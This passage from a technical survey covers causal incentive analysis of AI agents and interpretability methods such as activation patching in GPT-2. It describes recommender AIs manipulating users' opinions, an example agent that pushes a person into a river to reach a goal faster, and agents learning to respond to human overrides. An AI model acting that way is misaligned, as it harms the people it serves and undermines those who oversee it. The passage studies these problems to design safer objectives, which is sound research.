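The model that predicts clicks is also hard to train, because ordinary click data already contain the effects of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggested learning from users who have each seen only one post, or assuming that posts have independent effects. The commenter replied that the assumption of independent effects is false in practice and that using one post per user leaves far less data. The system would also need an accurate model of each person's original opinions. Real systems often have to pool data from many users, which makes it harder to separate opinions before the posts from opinions after them.

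### What the redesign does not prevent

The graph still has an arrow from posts to opinions, so opinions can change as a side effect. If every available post is inflammatory, the redesigned system will show inflammatory posts.

Armstrong and Gorman found a more serious problem that arises when the protected variable shares information with another. In their example, a game company's AI chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to someone with a mace comes to overrate maces and also learns to use one.

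| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's opinion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Both equally good | Not observed |

To remove the incentive to manipulate opinions, the company rewards the AI for the purchases players would make if they kept their original opinion. That requires a prediction for the last row, which never occurs in the data. If the AI has learned that purchases depend on opinions, it predicts a longsword and gains nothing by matching players with mace-wielding opponents. If it has learned that purchases depend on skill, it predicts a mace and keeps making those matches. Both rules fit the data perfectly. The company could protect skill too, but each additional protected variable leaves the AI less able to do its job.

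Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. Replying to Armstrong and Gorman, one of them agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive on it. By then the group had added "instrumental" to the term to make clear that the concept excludes side effects. Armstrong and Gorman thought the danger was greater than this suggests, because an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable.

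*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) later defined an *impact incentive*, which also covers side effects. This definition can help designers notice the problem, but they still need an objective that avoids it.

### Path-specific objectives

The recommender's new reward is a special case of a more general remedy, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) present in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political opinions are an example, because few people would trust a company to decide which opinions its recommender should encourage.

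Their method scores an action by its effects along all paths except those through the delicate variable. If *a* is the action and *Z* the delicate variable, the agent maximises

the utility of *a*, with *Z* set to the value it would have had under a default action.

Since *Z* no longer depends on *a*, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. Designers can estimate the default value in several ways:

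| Baseline | Value of *Z* | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What a trusted default policy would have led to | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | What a rule for its natural development predicts | They know how *Z* usually changes |
| Fixed | Its initial value | *Z* would change little anyway |

The redesigned recommender uses the fixed baseline because it holds opinions at their original values. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals, including some meant to stop agents from tampering with their own rewards, also amount to choosing a baseline.

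Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The objective removes the agent's reason to push the person but adds no penalty for pushing. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the cleared path.

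A major difficulty is that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine the quantity the agent should maximise. Suppose a good post today makes a user return tomorrow, and returning affects both their clicks and their opinions that day. The objective combines the clicks of the user who returned with the opinions the same user would have had after the default post, which might not have brought them back. Nobody can observe the same user both returning and staying away. In a simulator, one can run both cases with the same random inputs and combine the results. For real users, one needs further assumptions about how the two cases are related.

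According to Farquhar and colleagues, even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But in Armstrong and Gorman's example, a wrong prediction for the unobserved case can still lead the company's AI to choose the manipulative opponent, even though the AI has no formal incentive to change opinions.

The method also makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is still an open problem.

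Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated recommender that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The three baselines worked about equally well, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations increased the drift, because a system that correctly identifies a user's favourite topic shows it more often. A recommender with no incentive to change someone's opinions will still show them posts that would radicalise them, if those are the posts that interest them most today.

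## From diagrams to trained agents

The graphical tests depend on four assumptions: the graph is correct, the analyst knows the agent's utility, the agent follows an optimal policy, and it is clear which variables are decisions. Researchers have since tried to relax each one.

### Finding decisions by experiment

Analysts usually rely on judgement to choose which variables to draw as decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test instead. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. A firm passes this test because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

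To apply this definition, they build a *mechanised causal graph*, which gives each variable a second node for its *mechanism*, the rule by which the variable depends on its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is its policy. Intervening on a variable changes its value in one trial, whereas intervening on its mechanism changes the rule in every trial, so a learner has time to adapt.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse moves the way it chose, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left.

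| Change to the mechanisms | Chance of cheese after choosing right | After choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time and gets cheese at random, wherever it is | 50% | 50% | Either |

The mouse adapts when the experimenter changes either the ice or the location of the cheese, so arrows run from both mechanisms to its policy. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter cuts links in the graph. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The cheese affects nothing further in the graph, so it is the utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would stop reacting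 to either kind of change, which marks the choice as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under certain conditions. Agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. The test means the analyst no longer has to judge which variables are decisions and utilities, but it still assumes optimal behaviour. It can also fail when agents share a goal. For example, it treats a robot and the human it assists as one agent if both have the same utility. If the analyst leaves the cheese out of the graph, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's utility.

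The mechanised graph also exposed a problem with the redesigned recommender, which earns its reward from clicks predicted from users' original opinions. If developers train the click predictor on past clicks, a change in how posts influence people will change the predictor, which will in turn change the recommender's policy. By the new definition, the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no incentive to do so. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

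They also answer an objection by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. An analyst might draw only the critic as an agent. Its goal is accurate prediction, so the tests would find no instrumental control incentive on the reward, although the system as a whole clearly acts to increase it. The experimental procedure avoids this mistake by identifying the actor as a second agent. But the incentive concepts were defined for diagrams with one agent, so they don't apply to the corrected diagram. An analyst can still apply them to a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent, and the tests then find the expected incentive.

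### Several agents and several decisions

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended causal models to several agents. In its *causal games*, each agent has its own decisions and utilities. An analyst predicts the agents' behaviour with concepts from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents learn of it before they choose their policies.

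Suppose a driver gains 10 by speeding but pays a fine of 50 if an officer is on patrol. A patrol costs the officer 1, and catching a speeder is worth 5 to the officer. In equilibrium, the officer patrols on 20% of days and the driver speeds on 20%, which leaves both indifferent between their options. If the government announces that the fine will double, the officer patrols on only 10% of days in the new equilibrium, and the driver speeds as often as before. If the government secretly doubles the fine after both have settled on their policies, the officer still patrols on 20% of days, and a driver who speeds loses 10 on average instead of breaking even.

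One agent may also make several decisions in sequence. Causal Incentives, a research group that produced much of this work, lists a 2022 paper on such diagrams by Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The paper gives a complete graphical criterion for value of information in *soluble* diagrams, where one can find an optimal policy by solving the decisions one at a time in a suitable order.

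### What a robust agent must have learned

A sufficiently capable agent might know the correct causal graph even if an analyst does not. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure performance by regret, which here means lost expected utility.

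The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather. It gets a utility of 1 for carrying the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who wants to know whether clouds cause rain tells the agent about an intervention that will make the sky cloudy with probability *q* and otherwise keep the day dry.

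If *r* is the probability of rain after someone makes the sky cloudy, the total probability of rain is *qr*. An optimal agent takes the umbrella when *qr* exceeds ½. If it starts taking the umbrella at *q* = 0.625, then *r* is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. The researcher can find the chance of rain under a clear sky similarly, by mixing that intervention with one that forces rain. If that chance is 0.1 rather than 0.8, clouds cause rain. In larger graphs, the researcher starts with the variables closest to the utility and works backwards through their causes.

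An agent with some regret gives a less precise estimate of *r*. If its regret can be as high as 0.04, it might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.65, which places *r* between about 0.77 and 0.83. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under all *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and under random mixtures of them.
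- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine utility. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most actions of a robot would violate this condition.
- The researcher must know the utility function.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely tuned ones a variable can change without affecting expected utility. Richens and Everitt expected that the condition on the decision's effects could be relaxed. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions that affect utility through the environment.

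### World models in general agents

The 2024 theorem concerns agents that cope with new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. For a goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

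Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. A researcher asks the robot either to press a red button and then open the door at most *k* times in its next 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then open it more than *k* times. A capable robot presses blue when *k* is 50 and red when *k* is 90. It switches near 70, which reveals the probability. By repeating this for every action and outcome, the researcher can reconstruct the rules of the environment from the robot's first moves alone.

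If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.07. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.005, which is five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent and still know little about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to have learned any of these probabilities.

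Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. It also requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 result does, because an agent can reach every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

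*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the full state, provided that δ is below ½. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first move, the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the environment at all.

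*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was a more critical reply. It proved that if an agent is not optimal and chooses deterministically from its current state and goal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls can accumulate. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal agent to complete each step is less than 1% as likely to complete 500 such steps. The 2025 assumption is therefore unrealistic if it has to hold for all goals of every length. But this doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes *n* and whose proof needs good performance on only *n* well-chosen goals.

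Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is 0.032 at *n* = 100, about half the earlier one. At *n* = 10,000 it is still 0.026, while the earlier bound falls to 0.007, so the new bound is better only for shorter goals. Their certification algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows something the tester has already measured, but it can't tell the tester anything new about the environment.

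The 2025 theorem requires competence at many goals, so it doesn't cover a system trained for a single objective. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) addresses this case by measuring how much information about the environment is in a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. Such a policy does not contain all of that information.

### Testing language models for goal-directedness

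A world model shows what an agent knows about its environment, but not which goal it pursues or how consistently. Failure at a task doesn't show this either, because the agent may lack the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has for the goal it was given. If a model's results on the separate parts of a task imply that it could complete the whole task 80% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time, the shortfall suggests a lack of goal-directedness. Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed in the four main tasks. The models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

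Such a test depends on having measured the separate abilities correctly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a different approach. The researchers first tested a language model agent's basic abilities and then altered its environment. The agent's behaviour stayed consistent when the changes left the task equally difficult and when the agent had to reach an intermediate goal first, but it was sensitive to difficulty and to irrelevant objects that resembled goals. The researchers also used *probes*, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, to check whether the agent represented goal-relevant information before and after it reasoned.

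Like the test of Kenton and colleagues, these experiments test whether an agent's behaviour changes in response to changes in its situation. They measure how well the agent pursues a goal the experimenter assigned. An agent could score highly and still have picked up a different goal in training, the case that worries alignment researchers most.

### Incentives and dispositions

An incentive is something an optimal policy would exploit, while a disposition is a tendency that training produced. The two can differ even in an environment as simple as the mouse's. Suppose the cheese was always on the right during training, and one mouse learned to go right while another learned to follow the smell. Both always headed for the cheese. If the cheese is then moved to the left, both have an incentive to go left, but only the second mouse will do so. The diagram of the training environment is the same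 for both mice, so it can't show which disposition each one learned.

An agent may also keep a disposition after the incentive for it is removed. A recommender trained on actual clicks could learn to show inflammatory posts, and after a switch to a safer reward, it would keep showing them until further training changed its behavior.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of this. By their definition, the training process of a reinforcement learning system is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts when its actions have different consequences. They see this as an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. On this view, a developer can use incentive analysis before training a system to predict what training will push it towards. A language model is harder to classify, because it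 can change its plan when its instructions describe a new situation, even though its parameters stay fixed.

The prediction also depends on how the system learns. In a 2021 study summarised by Causal Incentives, Eric Langlois and Everitt examined what happens when people override an agent's actions. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, make different causal assumptions about the environment, which determine how overrides affect the policy each one learns. A developer who knows only the environment and the reward therefore can't tell whether the agent will learn to take human intervention into account.

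Observing a trained agent helps researchers predict its behaviour, but only partly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that a world model guides an agent's behaviour and derived bounds on what the agent might do in environments where nobody has observed it. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone. To predict more precisely, researchers need other evidence, such as what happens inside the network when it makes a decision.

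## Causal mediation analysis inside neural networks

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*. Researchers use it to find out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. The treatment is a change to the input, and the mediator is an internal component, such as an attention head.

### The original question

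In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that could eliminate the headaches would want to know how much of the drug's benefit would remain.

Suppose nobody takes aspirin without the drug, and half of all patients take it with the drug. A trial that assigns both at random finds these recovery rates:

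| | Without aspirin | With aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 50% | 80% |

Pearl's definitions then give three numbers:

- **Total effect.** Patients get the drug and take aspirin as they normally would. Recovery rises from 30% to 65%, or 35 points.
- **Natural direct effect.** Patients get the drug, but each takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Recovery rises to 50%, or 20 points.
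- **Natural indirect effect.** Patients don't get the drug, but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Recovery rises to 35%, or 5 points.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 25 points, 10 fewer than the total. The gap arises because the drug and aspirin together raise recovery by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and half the patients would take both. Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models, which have no such interaction.

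James Robins and Sander Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl later renamed them "natural", as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. Robins and Greenland also saw why these effects are hard to measure. Suppose a treatment leads some patients to take aspirin. To measure the treatment's indirect effect through aspirin, doctors would have to give aspirin to exactly those untreated patients who would have taken it if treated, and they can't identify those patients without treating them.

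The figure of 5 points therefore depends on the assumption that aspirin helps headache-prone patients as much as others. If aspirin raised recovery by 20 points in untreated patients who are prone to headaches and did nothing for the rest, the indirect effect would be 10 points. If it helped only the rest, the indirect effect would be zero. The trial result would be 40% in all three cases.

Pearl's general condition is that, among patients with the same measured background, the aspirin a patient would take under one treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under the other. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) calls these quantities "cross-worlds" because they combine two situations that the same patient can't be in at once. No experiment can check the condition directly. Without the condition, a randomised trial still identifies the total effect but gives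 only a range for the natural effects, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

A neural network seems to remove this obstacle. It is a structural causal model in which researchers know every function, and they can run it on the same sentence as often as they like. They can also record an activation, the output of an internal component, and insert it into a run on a different sentence. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this technique to study gender bias in GPT-2.

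After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had for "man".

Vig and colleagues did this for 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random parameters, so the bias came from training. Setting the most influential 4% of neurons together had as much effect as setting all of them. But the effects of setting neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0, so the individual scores indicated almost nothing about the size of the joint effect.

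Attention heads behaved differently. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and measured how each head affected the choice between continuing with "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small accounted for the effect of all 144, and the first six selected were in two of the middle layers. In all the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is far from linear.

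### Causal tracing

Interpretability researchers now usually call this kind of experiment *activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it.

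Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called *causal tracing* to look for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", so it usually gets the answer wrong.
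3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the researchers held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so that effect had depended on the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

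They then tried to change facts there with a method called ROME, which treats a weight matrix in one MLP as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key is the activation pattern for the subject, and the new value makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix so that it maps the key to the new value while disturbing other memories as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 facts, the model's accuracy on the edited statements rose from 22.2% to 99.8%.

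### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's success looked like strong evidence that tracing had found where the facts were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at nine layers. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

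ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is the situation that tracing creates.

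Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a run of the model carries information about a fact, but an editor needs to know where a change could override that information. Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. A more recent method, *Weight Patching* (2026), is designed to find the source of a behaviour in the parameters themselves. It compares a base model with a specialised version of it, and uses activation patching only as evidence of how information flows.

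### Redundant components

Patching can also give conflicting results about which components matter. Suppose a network's output is max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two activations, and changing the input raises both activations, and therefore the output, from 0 to 1.

There are two ways to measure the effect of *a*. *Denoising* starts from the baseline run, where *a* and *b* are both 0, and patches in the value 1 for *a*. The output becomes max(1, 0) = 1, so the effect is 1. *Noising* starts from the full run, where both are 1, and sets *a* back to 0. The output is still max(0, 1) = 1, so the effect is 0. The same holds for *b*. The total effect is 1, but the two denoising effects sum to 2 and the two noising effects sum to 0.

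| Output | Total effect | Denoising effect of each | Noising effect of each | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Denoising tests whether a component is enough to produce the effect, and noising tests whether the effect depends on it. Vig's and Meng's teams measured Pearl's natural indirect effect, which corresponds to denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers now use noising by default, so an older study and a newer one can disagree about a component even if neither contains an error.

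Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the *interaction*. Any component of a transformer can have one, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so information can always travel around the patched component. They prove that the interaction is no larger than the product of three things: how much changing the input changes the component, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves in between. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are nearly identical, which explains why the effects of heads added up in the GPT-2 study, where the prompts differed by one pronoun.

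They then ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and compared the rankings.

| Task | Difference between prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | A more substantial change | 0.513 |
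| Choosing which of two people receives something | Unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger GPT-2 models, the correlations for the last two rows fell as low as 0.10 and 0.15. The figure for gender bias is lower than one might expect from such similar prompts, perhaps because most heads have effects near zero, so small differences can change their ranking.

Some benchmarks use transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, so that researchers know the correct answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still give misleading results on a trained model.

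### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models contain something like the max example. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads that lets GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to". *Name mover* heads copy "Ann" to the output. If researchers remove them, *backup name movers* take over much of the copying. Noising gives the backups low scores because the main heads are still copying the name, and Wang's team found the backups only by removing several heads together.

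Denoising has the opposite weakness. Some heads in the circuit detect that "Bob" appears twice, which is useful only if other heads act on it. The detecting heads resemble the min example, and denoising gives them scores near zero. Scoring each head with both measures still doesn't show what a group of heads will do together. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 circuit heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by about 4.7 on its internal scale, but it fell by only 3.68 when they removed all 144 heads.

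*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers switched off a layer in a seven-billion-parameter model, later layers compensated for it. This makes it unclear whether an output should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the layers that would compensate if that layer were switched off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the compensation is imperfect and noisy but can still make a critical component look unimportant.

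Some of this may not be repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes part of it to components that counteract others even when the network is intact. Suppose one head adds 5 to the score of the correct name, and a later head subtracts 40% of what the first one wrote, leaving 3. Removing the first head lowers the score by 3 rather than 5. The network seems to have repaired the other 2, but the later head is following the same rule as before and now subtracts 0 instead of 2.

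In either case, a developer who removes the components that score highest for a dangerous behaviour can't assume that the behaviour is gone.

### The replacement value and the metric

Removing a component means replacing its activation with something else. Barez and colleagues list three common choices: zero, the component's average, and its value on another input. These can give different results. If a component outputs 3 on every input, it carries no information about the input, and replacing its activation with its average or its value on another input changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, may disrupt everything downstream, because the network needs that constant to work.

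A component's measured importance also depends on the metric. Suppose removing a component lowers the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 2. If the log-odds fall from 6 to 4, the probability of the correct answer drops from 99.8% to 98.2%. If they fall from 1 to −1, it drops from 73% to 27%. Measured by probability, the component would seem unimportant in the first case and decisive in the second, even though its effect on the log-odds is the same in both.

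### Activations the network never produces

In the max example, *a* and *b* are always equal on real inputs. Patching only one of them creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, and the measured effect depends on how the network responds to it. This is a different form of the cross-worlds problem from epidemiology, where researchers cannot observe a patient in the mixed state. They can run a network in that state, but the result may reveal little about how the network normally works.

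Interventions often move a network's activations outside their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with all three of the popular kinds of intervention it examined, even when the model's behaviour looked right.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how patching a direction in a network's activations can produce a convincing but false explanation. One direction may record the answer but have no effect on later layers, while another could affect the output but is the same for every input. Patching along the diagonal between them carries the recorded difference into the direction that affects the output. The answer changes as the researcher hoped, but through a pathway that the network doesn't use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice and argued that an explanation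 found this way can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model.

Several remedies keep the network closer to its usual states. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions *causal scrubbing*, which draws replacement activations from other real inputs, and *optimal ablation*, which chooses the replacement that distorts the network least. Not every unnatural state is harmful, so the paper also provides cases where the harmful interventions are known and uses them to test detection methods.

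### Causal abstraction

Patching shows that a component matters but not what it computes. *Causal abstraction* addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as a high-level causal explanation consistent with the network's low-level causal structure.

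Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum in certain neurons. On the input 1, 2, 3, those neurons should hold 3, and on 4, 5, 6 they should hold 9. The researcher copies their activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer. Checking for a specific answer is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes.

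Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers first search for a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

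The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some set of activations that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm on that input and choose new activations that produce the required answer. With such maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the task of choosing the right name in untrained language models with random parameters.

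Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but it requires assuming that networks encode information linearly, which may not always be true. The theory alone sets no limit on how complicated a map may be. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on. A simple map that works in the trained model but not in a random one is therefore better evidence than high accuracy alone.

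### Many perfect explanations

Even strict criteria can leave many candidate circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms, as causal abstraction does, and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

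As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so matching its outputs is an easy test. A language model's behaviour on varied text should rule out far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject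 an otherwise sound explanation.

An explanation may not need to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, several can be acceptable. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to know which algorithm the model is actually running, for instance to judge how it will behave on untested inputs.

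### Current practice

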